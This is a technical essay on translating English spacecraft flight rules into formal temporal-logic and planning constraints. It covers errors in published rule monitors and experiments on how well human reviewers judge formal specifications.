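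In ConFRM, authors can link a rule to its hazard report, to the telemetry it mentions and to other rules. When a telemetry definition or a rule changes, ConFRM lists the rules linked to it. A change to B15-24 would therefore put planning rule 3.9.3 on a list for review, provided someone had linked the two. The authors would still have to decide whether 3.9.3 needed changing.

ConFRM also saves a version of each rule at every stage, as it moves from draft to open (ready for wider review), then to approved and eventually to retired. Users can compare any two versions and read reviewers' comments. By 2006, NASA had a web database that routed change requests to reviewers, but authors still copied pages from the rule book into a file and marked their changes there.

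Before publication, ConFRM can find values that are still "to be determined" and links to rules that do not exist. Where a rule has formal limits or activity descriptions, the design also allows for logical checks, such as whether two rules contradict each other or a range of permitted values is empty. These checks do not apply to prose. If an author wrote "300 seconds" in the text and 30 in the activity description of the same record, a person would have to notice the difference.

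Finally, ConFRM was to export the rules as documents for people, limits for the monitoring displays, and planning rules with activity descriptions for the station's planning system. Controllers would no longer have had to retype approved rules, but someone would still have had to write the formal descriptions.

Barreiro and colleagues had prototyped each feature but had not yet combined them in one application, and the planned links to other software were still in development. They expected a preliminary version in September 2010. No later publication appears to report that ConFRM, or a named successor, entered use. NASA JPL's current rule checker runs rules that each project's team has coded, and its documentation warns that the results depend on how well the team writes and maintains those rules.

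## Turning an English rule into a logical constraint

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) say that translating English rules into a formal language by hand is slow and error-prone. The finished formula is often a single line, but much of the effort goes into working out what the English words refer to. *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes how Kurklu translated the rules for LADEE, a NASA probe that orbited the Moon. The biggest challenges were finding command parameters that matched the terms in the English rules and programming patterns that worked, while coding errors caused little trouble.

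### The steps, using the amplifier rule

The rule that the amplifier must come on 300 seconds before the Ka-band modulator takes six steps to translate.

1. Identify the terms. The rule mentions two events, switching on the amplifier and switching on the modulator, and one length of time.
2. Map each term to something the program can read. In a command sequence, the events are two "turn on" commands with different values. In a domain model, they are actions, or changes in facts such as "amplifier on".
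3. Choose a pattern. This rule sets an order with a minimum gap.
4. Fix the time bounds and the starting state. The rationale shows that the gap is at least 300 seconds. The amplifier may already be on when the sequence begins, so the program needs to know whether it is on and since when.
5. Write the formula. Let $t_A$ be the last time the amplifier came on and $t_M$ the time the modulator comes on. Whenever the modulator comes on, the amplifier must be on and $t_M - t_A \ge 300$.
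6. Try examples on both sides of each boundary, and decide the right verdict for each one before running the program.

The mapping in step 2 can take a lot of manual work. One LADEE rule limited how soon a device could start working after it got power. To check this rule, LADEE's checker used a handwritten table that paired each power command with an activation command, because no program could calculate the pairs.

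In 2011, Barringer and colleagues published monitors for the amplifier rule and seven others. These monitors are programs that read a series of commands in order and report violations. The table compares the verdicts the engineers would presumably want with those the printed code produces.

| Example (times in seconds) | Wanted | Printed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier on at 0, modulator on at 299 | Reject | Reject |
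| Amplifier on at 0, modulator on at 300 | Accept | Reject |
| Amplifier on at 0, modulator on at 301 | Accept | Accept |
| Amplifier on since the day before, modulator on at 50 | Accept | Reject |
| Amplifier on at 0, off at 400, on at 405, modulator on at 500 | Depends on the hardware | Reject |

The monitor reports an error if the modulator comes on "within" 300 seconds of the amplifier, and the code defines "within" as less than or equal to. It therefore rejects a gap of exactly 300 seconds, although the accompanying text allows it. A planner that minimises time will choose exactly 300 seconds whenever it can, so this mistake would affect ordinary plans.

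The fourth example fails because the monitor always starts with the amplifier off. In the last example, the monitor restarts the count after a five-second interruption, although the rule's entry leaves open whether the amplifier needs a new warm-up.

### The eight rules as patterns

Barringer and colleagues chose rules from three NASA missions. The formal versions in the table follow the English wording, but the printed monitors depart from it in several places.

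| Rule | Requirement | Pattern | Formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | At most five commands per second | Rate limit | $N(t) \le 5$ for every time $t$ |
| R2 | No command depends on timing finer than one second | Limit on a command's values | $\textit{deadline} - \textit{start} \ge 1$ for every command |
| R3 | No powering on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C | Precondition | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{power on} \rightarrow T_i \ge -20)$ for every sensor $i$ |
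| R4 | Acquire and maintain a sun-pointing attitude in no more than 30 minutes | Maximum duration | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{order} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 30}\,\textit{sun-pointing})$ |
| R5 | No attitude-control command within one second of a mode command | Minimum duration | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{mode command} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{\le 1}\,\neg\textit{attitude command})$ |
| R6 | Amplifier on 300 seconds before the modulator | Order with a minimum gap | $t_M - t_A \ge 300$ |
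| R7 | No main thruster firing in fine point mode | Exclusion | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{firing} \wedge \textit{fine point})$ |
| R8 | Only the listed mode changes | Allowed transitions | $\mathbf{G}(\textit{SPM} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\textit{SPM} \vee \textit{DB3}))$, and a similar formula for each other mode |

Here $N(t)$ is the number of commands from time $t$ up to, but not including, one second later. $\mathbf{F}_{\le 30}$ means "at some point in the next 30 minutes", $\mathbf{G}_{\le 1}$ means "throughout the next second", and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next state".

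In R3, "shall not be powered on" could mean that nobody may switch the instrument on, or that it may not be running. The monitor uses the first meaning, so an instrument that is already running when a sensor drops to −25 °C causes no violation. Barringer and colleagues describe the rule as a condition on a command, which supports this reading. The monitor tracks each sensor separately, and if two get too cold, both have to warm up before anyone may switch the instrument on. But a sensor that has not yet sent a reading cannot block the command.

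The monitor for R4 stops checking once it finds a message, sent within 30 minutes of the order, that the spacecraft is pointing at the sun. A spacecraft that reached the attitude after 20 minutes and lost it after 25 would pass, although the rule also requires it to "maintain" the attitude. The formula in the table has the same gap. To fix this, the modeller needs to know how long the spacecraft must hold the attitude, which the rule doesn't specify. It may be until the next command to turn. The monitor also gives a false alarm if the log ends ten minutes after the order with no message yet, because the spacecraft still has 20 minutes left.

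R5 depends on whether a mode command is an attitude-control command. If it is, the formula in the table forbids every mode command, because "throughout the next second" includes the present moment. The printed code gives the two kinds of command different names, so it allows two mode commands half a second apart.

R8 refers to a diagram of modes. From SPM, in which the solar arrays face the sun, the spacecraft may enter only DB3, a mode for turning. From there it may enter the more precise DB2. The rule applies "under nominal flight operations", but the monitor has no such condition, and none of its transitions lead back to SPM. If controllers commanded a return to SPM in an emergency, the monitor would report a violation.

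Barringer and colleagues run all eight monitors on a log of four mode changes. One change, from DB2 to a mode called DVM, breaks R8. R2 applies to every command, but the other monitors pass vacuously, meaning that the situations their rules govern never occur in this log. Testing those monitors would require logs with events such as thruster firings and temperature readings, including some that break each rule.

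### Pattern catalogues and restricted English

Modellers do not have to invent each formula. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 22 patterns for mobile robots, each with a formula to fill in. One of their examples shows why a tested formula helps. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write

$$\mathbf{F}(\textit{kitchen} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{office}),$$

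which requires a visit to the kitchen with an office visit after it. But a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again also satisfies this. If the first office visit is wrong, the formula needs a second part, $\neg\textit{office}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{kitchen}$, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

A modeller using a catalogue still has to interpret the English. Two of its authors separately analysed 436 requirements written in English. They could not express 66 with the patterns, and at least one of the two found another 102 ambiguous. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112. Some of the 156 disagreements may be harmless, since different patterns can sometimes describe the same behaviour. But both people knew the catalogue well, so a requirement that seems clear to one modeller may still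 be formalised differently by another.

Another approach is to restrict the English. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) presents a NASA tool that turns sentences in a fixed form into temporal logic. A sentence names the mode or period in which the requirement applies, any further condition, the component, the timing and the required response. The thruster rule could become "In fine_point mode the spacecraft shall never satisfy firing". FRET shows the exact meaning of each sentence in words and diagrams, and users can simulate the formula to check that it matches what they meant. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, and reports that FRET can also check realisability, which is whether any system could meet the requirements.

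The restricted words have exact meanings that can differ from ordinary English. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) lists ten timing options and notes that FRET uses "eventually" when the author omits the timing. If someone wrote the thruster rule as a requirement to satisfy "not firing" and left out "always", one moment without firing would be enough. "After 300 seconds" means that the response does not hold within 300 seconds and does hold at the 301st. A modulator rule written this way would require the crew to turn the modulator on at the 301st second, while the flight rule only permits them to turn it on from then. Requiring the modulator to stay off "for 300 seconds" would be closer to the flight rule.

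FRET also lacks first-order logic, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), so a modeller can't express "any temperature sensor" directly. For R3, they would have to list the sensors and update the list if the spacecraft's design changed.

### Forbidden combinations

R7, "No firing of main thrusters while spacecraft is in fine point mode", forbids a combination of two things that are each acceptable alone. Fine point mode keeps the spacecraft steady and precisely aimed, for example to collect science data. In LTL, the rule is

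$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{firing} \wedge \textit{fine point}).$$

The English wording restricts firing the thrusters in fine point mode. The formula is symmetrical, so it also rules out entering that mode with the thrusters already on. After a command to enter fine point mode, the monitor that Barringer and colleagues wrote treats a firing command as an error until the mode changes, but it reports nothing if the thrusters were already firing when the spacecraft entered the mode.

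Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, set out the syntax and exact meaning of PDDL3's constraints. The thruster rule takes two lines:

```
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (firing) (fine-point)))))
```

`always` covers every state in the plan, from first to last. If the starting state contains `fine-point`, the constraint applies from the beginning, even if no command enters the mode. PDDL3 constraints can refer only to facts about states, not to actions, so the domain model needs a fact `firing` that is true while the thrusters are on. If the model treats a burn as instantaneous, as the rover model treats driving, no state contains `firing` and every plan satisfies the constraint vacuously.

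PDDL3 has other operators for order and deadlines. `sometime-before` requires one fact to have held in an earlier state whenever another holds. For "no pictures until the camera is ready", it accepts a plan that leaves the camera off all day, which the ordinary "until" would reject. For the amplifier and modulator, however, it would wrongly accept a plan that switches the amplifier on and off again before using the modulator.

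`always-within` could express R4, with a limit of 30 between the order and the sun-pointing attitude. But in a plan without timed actions, PDDL3 counts steps instead of minutes, so the limit would allow 30 steps of any length.

For a plan with start and end times, a program can check a forbidden pair directly. Let the firing last from $s_F$ to $e_F$ and the fine-point period from $s_P$ to $e_P$. They overlap if each starts before the other ends:

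$$s_F < e_P \quad\text{and}\quad s_P < e_F.$$

Suppose the spacecraft is in fine point mode from second 600 to second 1,200.

| Firing | Starts before fine pointing ends? | Ends after fine pointing starts? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 560 | Yes | No | None |
| 560 to 600 | Yes | No | None, but the periods touch |
| 580 to 620 | Yes | Yes | 20 seconds |
| 700 to 730 | Yes | Yes | 30 seconds |
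| 1,200 to 1,230 | No | Yes | None, but the periods touch |

The monitor from 2011 catches the firing at 700 but misses the one at 580, because the firing command comes before the mode command.

Tools differ on whether touching periods overlap. In PDDL3, if a firing ends at the moment fine pointing starts, both changes happen in one step and no state contains both facts, so the plan passes. In NASA's planning tool PlanDev, a period includes both endpoints by default, as NASA's *Interval* documents, so the two periods share an instant. A modeller should also ask whether the spacecraft needs time to settle after a burn. If it needs 30 seconds, the modeller can add 30 to $e_F$ before testing for an overlap, and the firing from 560 to 600 then breaks the rule.

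PlanDev's sample code contains several checks of this kind. One in NASA's *Examples* forbids a downlink (sending data to Earth) during an occultation, when another body blocks the line of sight. Another applies the rule that activities of the same type must not overlap, by reporting a violation when more than one data-collection activity is under way.

Some rules forbid a combination of more than two things. Suppose a spacecraft can power any two of its three heaters but not all three. The formula is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(a \wedge b \wedge c)$, and forbidding each pair would be too strict. All three heaters are on together if the latest start comes before the earliest end. If they run from 0 to 100 seconds, 50 to 150 and 90 to 200, the latest start is 90 and the earliest end is 100, so the plan breaks the rule for ten seconds.

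### Inside the model or beside it

A modeller can build the thruster rule into the domain model by requiring the spacecraft to be out of fine point mode throughout any action that fires the thrusters. As with the rover's stowed arm, the modeller has to add the condition to every such action. The planner will then never return a plan that breaks the rule as the modeller understood it.

A PDDL3 constraint needs to appear only once. Gerevini and Long allow constraints in either the domain file or the problem file, because some are operating procedures that every plan must respect. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) describes how to translate such constraints into the planning problem itself. It covers five operators, including `always` and `sometime-before`, but none with a time limit, so a rule like R4 would need another method.

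If the checker reuses the planner's constraint, it will repeat any mistake made in translating the English rule. A separate check written directly from the English rule avoids this. The check is even more independent if it uses the command sequence that software generates from the plan. It then looks for the commands that fire the thrusters and change modes, so it does not depend on the model's facts being right. It can also catch errors made when the software turns the plan into commands.

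If the rule exists only as a separate check, the planner does not apply it while planning and may return one forbidden plan after another. Someone then has to correct each plan or rerun the planner with extra restrictions. A team can avoid both problems by building the rule into the model and also keeping an independently written check. This takes extra work, since two people have to interpret the rule and any change to it has to be made in both versions.

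### Errors at boundaries

The monitors for R1 show that a result can depend on whether a time limit includes its endpoint. The 2011 monitor starts a count at each command and reports an error if a sixth command comes no more than one second after the first. A sequence with five commands stamped second 10 and five stamped second 11 therefore fails, because the first command at second 11 is the sixth in the count and comes exactly one second after the first command at second 10.

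LADEE's version ends the count as soon as the time stamp increases, so the sequence passes with the same limit of five. The limit exists because of the speed of the onboard computer, so the right version depends on whether that computer can handle five commands at the start of each second.

The LADEE version has its own weakness. It counts only commands with equal time stamps, so ten commands a tenth of a second apart would pass. A second LADEE monitor covers this gap by flagging any command whose time is not a whole second. But it gives a warning rather than an error, so the rate limit depends partly on someone acting on the warning.

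That second monitor, LADEE's version of R2, tests something different from the 2011 version. The 2011 monitor requires each command's deadline to be more than one second after its start, so it rejects a deadline exactly one second later, although the English rule only forbids timing finer than a second.

| Command | 2011 monitor | LADEE monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 10.0 seconds, deadline 0.2 seconds later | Reject | Accept |
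| Starts at 10.5 seconds, deadline 5 seconds later | Accept | Warn |

Both versions are proxies for the actual requirement that the command's success must not depend on finer timing. Neither program can verify that from the time stamps alone.

The word "within" often causes trouble because it can include or exclude the limit. In the 2011 code, it includes the limit. In Kurklu and Havelund's example, a device must activate within 30 time units of getting power, but their code tests for fewer than 30, so a gap of exactly 30 fails.

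Similarly, a second page of sample constraints in NASA's current documentation for PlanDev, also titled *Examples*, has code that doesn't match its English rule. The rule says solar panels may turn at no more than 3 degrees per second unless the spacecraft is idle. The code requires the rate to be less than 3, so it rejects a rate of exactly 3. It also accepts −5, which is 5 degrees per second in the other direction. Testing the rates 3 and −5 would reveal both errors.

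A loop can also end one step too early. Barringer and colleagues print a check for R7 in MATLAB, a programming language earlier missions used for such checks, before introducing their own monitor. The MATLAB loop runs while `i < c`, where `i` is the position in the log and `c` is the number of commands, so it never examines the last command. If a log contained only a command to enter fine point mode and then one to fire the main thrusters, the program would miss the violation and report that all tests had passed. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes this. A test log with a violation in the middle would not have exposed the error, so testers should also put violations in the first and last positions.

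LADEE's printed monitor for a forbidden overlap looks for a command called "dispable x" instead of "disable x". The typo is in the branch that handles one feature's activation being listed before the other's disabling, with the same time stamp. As printed, that branch never matches, so the program misses the violation, and a casual test can fail to reveal the error. Kurklu and Havelund printed generic versions of their code without mission data, so the typo may exist only in the paper.

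PlanDev's two ways of writing constraints follow opposite conventions. In one, the author describes what should be true, as NASA's *Concepts* explains. In the sample code for the other, the condition describes the violation. If someone copied a condition from one to the other without negating it, the resulting constraint would approve every forbidden case and reject every permitted one.

### Errors in the starting state

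Suppose yesterday's sequence left the spacecraft in fine point mode and today's begins by firing the main thrusters. The 2011 monitor for R7 starts checking only after a command to enter fine point mode. Today's sequence has no such command, so the monitor doesn't flag the firing. The MATLAB version doesn't flag it either, because it sets the mode to 0 at the start and fine point mode is represented by 2.

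Kurklu and Havelund's monitor avoids this for a similar LADEE rule, which forbids changing a value while a component is in a particular mode. The monitor reads the starting mode from a configuration and updates it after each mode command. This works only if the configuration matches the spacecraft's real state when the sequence starts.

R6 and R8 also have fixed starting states, with the amplifier off and the spacecraft in SPM. If these are wrong, they usually cause a false alarm, which someone will probably investigate, whereas a wrong starting state in R7 hides a real violation.

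Sometimes the starting state is unknown. PlanDev allows gaps in the recorded history of a value, so the author of a constraint may have to choose a default. If the default for an unknown mode is "not fine point", the check allows firing during the gap. A default of "fine point" forbids firing, which is safer for this rule but may reject acceptable plans.

### Rules that need geometry or simulation

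Some rules use terms that do not appear in the command sequence or the domain model at all. Barringer and colleagues give the example that an instrument must never point into the sun, and suggest using a simulator for it. The logic is easy. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the direction in which the instrument points, $\mathbf{s}$ the direction of the sun, both as vectors of length 1, and $\theta$ the smallest safe angle between them. The rule is

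$$\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{s} \le \cos\theta).$$

Calculating $\mathbf{d}$ at every moment is the hard part. A command to turn the spacecraft specifies its final attitude, but not the attitudes it passes through on the way. If the safe angle is 30 degrees, an instrument can start 40 degrees to one side of the sun and finish 40 degrees to the other. Both attitudes satisfy the rule, but the shortest turn between them may sweep the instrument across the sun, and a check on the commands alone would miss that violation.

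Aviation rules raise the same problem. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into logical formulas for an unmanned aircraft. They left out rules about specific heights and distances because their model didn't represent them. One of the three rules requires two aircraft approaching head-on, "or approximately so", to turn right if there is a danger of collision. They wrote this as $\mathbf{G}(\textit{object approaching} \rightarrow \textit{direction right})$. The single fact "object approaching" stands for both the angle of approach and the danger of collision, so something outside the formula has to determine when it is true.

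Another rule requires left turns near an aerodrome unless the pilot is "told otherwise". Webster and colleagues used one fact to cover every way a pilot could be told otherwise, including ground signals and instructions from air traffic control. They also added an exception for an approaching object, which the English rule lacks, so that the constraint would not conflict with the rule to turn right. They note that many rules still have an unstated exception, because a pilot is expected to judge whether following the rule would be dangerous.

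Webster, Cameron and colleagues later dealt with distance in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, where they checked a rule against flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Their formula requires that the aircraft's control program never record the separation as unsafe, meaning less than 500 feet from one other aircraft, so it covers only part of the English rule. To calculate the distance, they added a simple physical model of two aircraft meeting head-on at the same altitude.

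With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach in this model was 1,129 feet. A detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same manoeuvre. The aircraft changed heading instantly in the simple model but turned gradually in the simulator. When Webster and colleagues added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet. All three figures satisfy the 500-foot rule, but if the limit had been 900 feet, the manoeuvre would have passed even in the improved model and broken the rule in the simulator.

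## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A program can test a plan against a constraint, but only someone who knows the spacecraft can judge whether the constraint is right. That person often doesn't read temporal logic or PDDL, so the team has to decide what to show them. Each option makes some errors easy to see and others hard to see.

### What to show the expert

| The expert reviews | Easy to see | Likely to stay hidden |
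|---|---|---|
| English paraphrases of the constraints | A wrong number, a missing exception, an outdated rule | A formula that differs from its paraphrase, a rule that nobody wrote |
| Diagrams | A wrong change of state, such as a camera going straight from off to ready | A condition that links two diagrams |
| The model itself | A missing precondition or effect, if the expert can read the language | What several actions can do in combination |
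| Example plans | A missing safety step, activities in the wrong order | Errors that these plans do not trigger, good plans that the model forbids |

A missing rule is hard to find by reading the rules. Suppose someone deletes R3, the ban on powering on an instrument in the cold, from the eight rules in the previous section. The other seven are still reasonable, so a reviewer who goes down the list can approve every one. To find the gap, the reviewer has to start from a different list. They could take each hazard report and ask which rule controls that hazard, or take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to send.

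Example plans can expose a missing rule. An engineer who reads "unstow, sample, drive" may notice that the rover never stows its arm. The omission is easier to notice if the plan includes the state at each step, so that the last line reads "drive, arm out". If the model has no facts about the arm, the listed states can't include its position, and the engineer has to remember the arm unprompted.

Reviewers cannot tell that a model is too restrictive by reading the planner's plans, because the plans that the model wrongly forbids never appear. The expert can instead write a plan that should work, and the modeller can run it through a validator. If the validator rejects the plan, either the model or the expert is wrong, and the step where the plan fails is a good place to start looking.

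### The capture-the-flag experiment

Some researchers recommend formal specifications because they believe people can interpret them. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Only three cited social science research to support it, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 adults recruited from a volunteer pool at MIT and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw a grid with the starting position of a capture-the-flag game. Blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants also saw a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can handle measured quantities and time limits.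 They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game for blue.

There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid because blue can obey it and still lose.

After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

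A made-up specification shows why the task is difficult:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\textit{distance to red} > 1) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\textit{at flag}).$$

The specification requires blue to stay more than one square from every red player for 30 steps and to reach the flag within 20. The natural plan is to fetch the flag and carry it home, which satisfies the specification and wins. But a robot that reaches the flag and stays there also satisfies it, without ever bringing the flag home. The specification is therefore invalid, and a participant who thought only of the natural plan would wrongly judge it valid.

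On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33 percent. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants erred towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one because the flaw may go unfixed.

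Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with one statement per line and indentation to show nesting, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Participants also did not make significantly more errors on longer or more deeply nested specifications, although all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

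Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation was 0.279, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were also very confident, and their confidence was not significantly lower when they were wrong, so a team would learn little from asking such a reviewer how sure they are.

### Asking reviewers for examples

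The obvious remedy is to make reviewers work through examples before they decide. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu co-wrote, tested this with a simpler game. A blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

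A control group answered without drawing anything. Two other groups first had to draw paths on the grid, either three that obeyed the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program checked whether each path obeyed the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
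| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing took up to twice as long, with no significant differences in accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first experiment, but the two figures are not directly comparable because having two possible answers instead of three raises the accuracy expected from guessing to 50 percent.

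The paths participants drew help explain the result. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn correct paths than those who rejected it. They had drawn three winning paths but hadn't found the losing path that the specification also allowed. Some participants correctly rejected an invalid specification, but based on a losing path that it did not allow.

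Finding three winning paths does little to show that a specification is valid, because a single losing path makes it invalid. One participant seems to have understood this, writing "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal'" and describing a search for ways to get caught. Reviewers of flight rules could do the same by asking how a spacecraft could obey every rule and still damage itself. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, do better than experts in logic.

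### Common misreadings of temporal logic

The modeller who translates a rule can also misunderstand the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course and researchers with some LTL experience to translate between English and LTL in both directions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

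| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, and the most common mistake was to leave out "always". For the rover's stowage rule, this mistake gives $\textit{moving} \rightarrow \textit{stowed}$ instead of $\mathbf{G}(\textit{moving} \rightarrow \textit{stowed})$. Without the $\mathbf{G}$, the formula applies only to the first state, so every plan passes if the rover is parked at the start.

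When reading formulas, people often misunderstood "until". Half of the 2021 students, nine of the 11 students in 2022 and two of the researchers thought that $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ allows $q$ never to happen, although it requires $q$ to happen eventually. Others thought that $p$ has to stop when $q$ begins, which the formula does not require.

A review based on English paraphrases can miss these misreadings. Suppose a modeller formalises "no pictures until the camera is ready" with the ordinary "until", which also requires the camera to become ready at some point. A colleague with the same misconception translates the formula back into the original sentence, and the expert approves it. The checker then rejects a harmless plan that leaves the camera off all day. A program that generated the paraphrase from the formula would avoid this if it stated explicitly that the camera has to become ready.

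Standard LTL describes infinite runs, but plans are finite. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) also studies the finite-run version of the logic and again finds mistakes among experts. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor, based on this research, for people who want practice.

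### From game players to engineers

Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability might hold in some abstract sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". The paper is more cautious and does not tie its results directly to how people would perform on real robots. This is because the participants were new to the task, had no sense of how often specifications were wrong, and lost only part of a small payment for mistakes.

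Engineers also usually face an easier question than the participants, who had to decide whether a whole specification guaranteed a win. Engineers who review requirements in English, as they did for the Remote Agent, can check whether each one is true of their spacecraft. The 45 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do. But someone still has to decide whether the rules are sufficient together, which is much closer to what the participants had to do.

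Knowing the system helps an engineer think of ways it could fail, but it can also make it harder to read a specification carefully. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Rick Vinter on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification mentioned familiar things, they tended to reason informally instead of following the logic. An engineer who knows that the amplifier needs at least 300 seconds to warm up might read "300 seconds before" as "at least 300 seconds before" and not notice that the formula requires exactly 300.

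The bias towards approval is more likely to carry over. Vinter found it among people trained in Z, and Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed Greenman's participants' judgements of whether single runs satisfied a formula. Those participants were more accurate than the game players, even though many were students. They had more training and only two answers to choose from, and judging one run is simpler than judging every run a specification allows.

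On a real project, most rules may well be correct, and a reviewer who has approved fifty in a row may expect the next one to be correct too. These experiments didn't test that. A team could test it by slipping a few deliberately wrong rules into the list and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Structured English and diagrams

NASA's FRET derives the formula from the sentence the expert reads, so the team needs no separate paraphrase. For the rover, that sentence might be "In driving mode the rover shall always satisfy arm_stowed". An engineer can check whether driving is the right mode, "always" the right timing and a stowed arm the right response.

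The sentence does not define `arm_stowed`. It could mean that the last command was to stow the arm, or that a sensor has detected the arm in its latch. If the motor jams, the first meaning holds while the arm is still out. The expert therefore needs a definition of each term as well as the sentences.

Translating STL into English did not improve accuracy in the 2023 experiment, so plain wording alone may not help reviewers much. However, that English kept all the nesting of the original formula, while a FRET requirement is a single sentence. FRET's simulator may be more useful than its English, because the expert can try a case such as "the arm comes out halfway through the drive" and see whether the requirement fails.

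itSIMPLE is a graphical tool for building planning models. The modeller draws the domain in UML, a set of diagrams that software engineers use, and the tool generates PDDL from the drawings. A class diagram shows the types of object and their properties, and a state diagram shows how actions change an object. An engineer who has never seen PDDL can follow the arrows and notice that a camera goes from off to ready without warming up.

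The rover's missing precondition would be harder to spot. Suppose the rover's position and its arm have separate diagrams. The position diagram has an arrow from A to B for driving, and the arm diagram has arrows between stowed and out. Both look right, but the rule connects the two, so it should appear as a condition on the driving arrow, and a reviewer has to notice that it is absent. Reviewers can look for such gaps by taking each action and asking whether the state in each diagram matters to it, such as whether the arm's state matters when the rover drives.

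### Quality criteria for models

Vallati and McCluskey argue that the overall quality of a planning model, meaning how well it captures its domain, cannot be measured directly, so they divide it into aspects that people can, in principle, assess. One aspect, physical quality, requires the knowledge to be written down in a lasting model that people can access and understand. The Mars Express rule about the spacing of maintenance windows, which was in the solver's code, would do badly on this criterion.

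The modeller's interpretation of the requirements also depends on background knowledge, such as textbooks and earlier models. A reviewer can read the requirements and the model, but the interpretation may exist only in the modeller's head. Asking the modeller to explain to an engineer why each action has its preconditions would reveal some of it.

According to Vallati and McCluskey, modellers usually rewrite a model for speed after experts have helped to test and validate it, and automatic rewriting tends to make the model harder to read. The planner then runs a version that the experts have not reviewed. The team could keep the readable version as the reference and, if both versions are in PDDL, compare them with D-VAL.

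Unexpected plans can also reveal missing requirements, and Vallati and McCluskey point to work on this by Tiago Vaquero, one of itSIMPLE's developers. A review should therefore continue after the experts approve the model, with someone who knows the spacecraft reading the first plans it produces.

### Choosing between examples

Siu and colleagues propose exploring three ways to make specifications easier to review: showing people several versions to choose from, adding examples of what a specification allows, and rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that suit human readers. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) combine the first two in PICK, a tool described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They designed it for formal expressions written by a language model, but the method works on candidates from any source.

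Suppose the requirement is that a red light is on in exactly one state. Two candidates are

$$\neg r\;\mathbf{U}\;(r \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{F}(r \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r).$$

The first formula is correct. The second requires only that the light is on at some point and stays off afterwards, so it also allows the light to come on several times before that. To separate them, PICK might show the user a run in which the light is on in the second state and again in the fourth, which only the second formula allows. The user can reject this run without reading either formula. A rejection counts as a vote against the second formula, and PICK normally drops it after two such votes.

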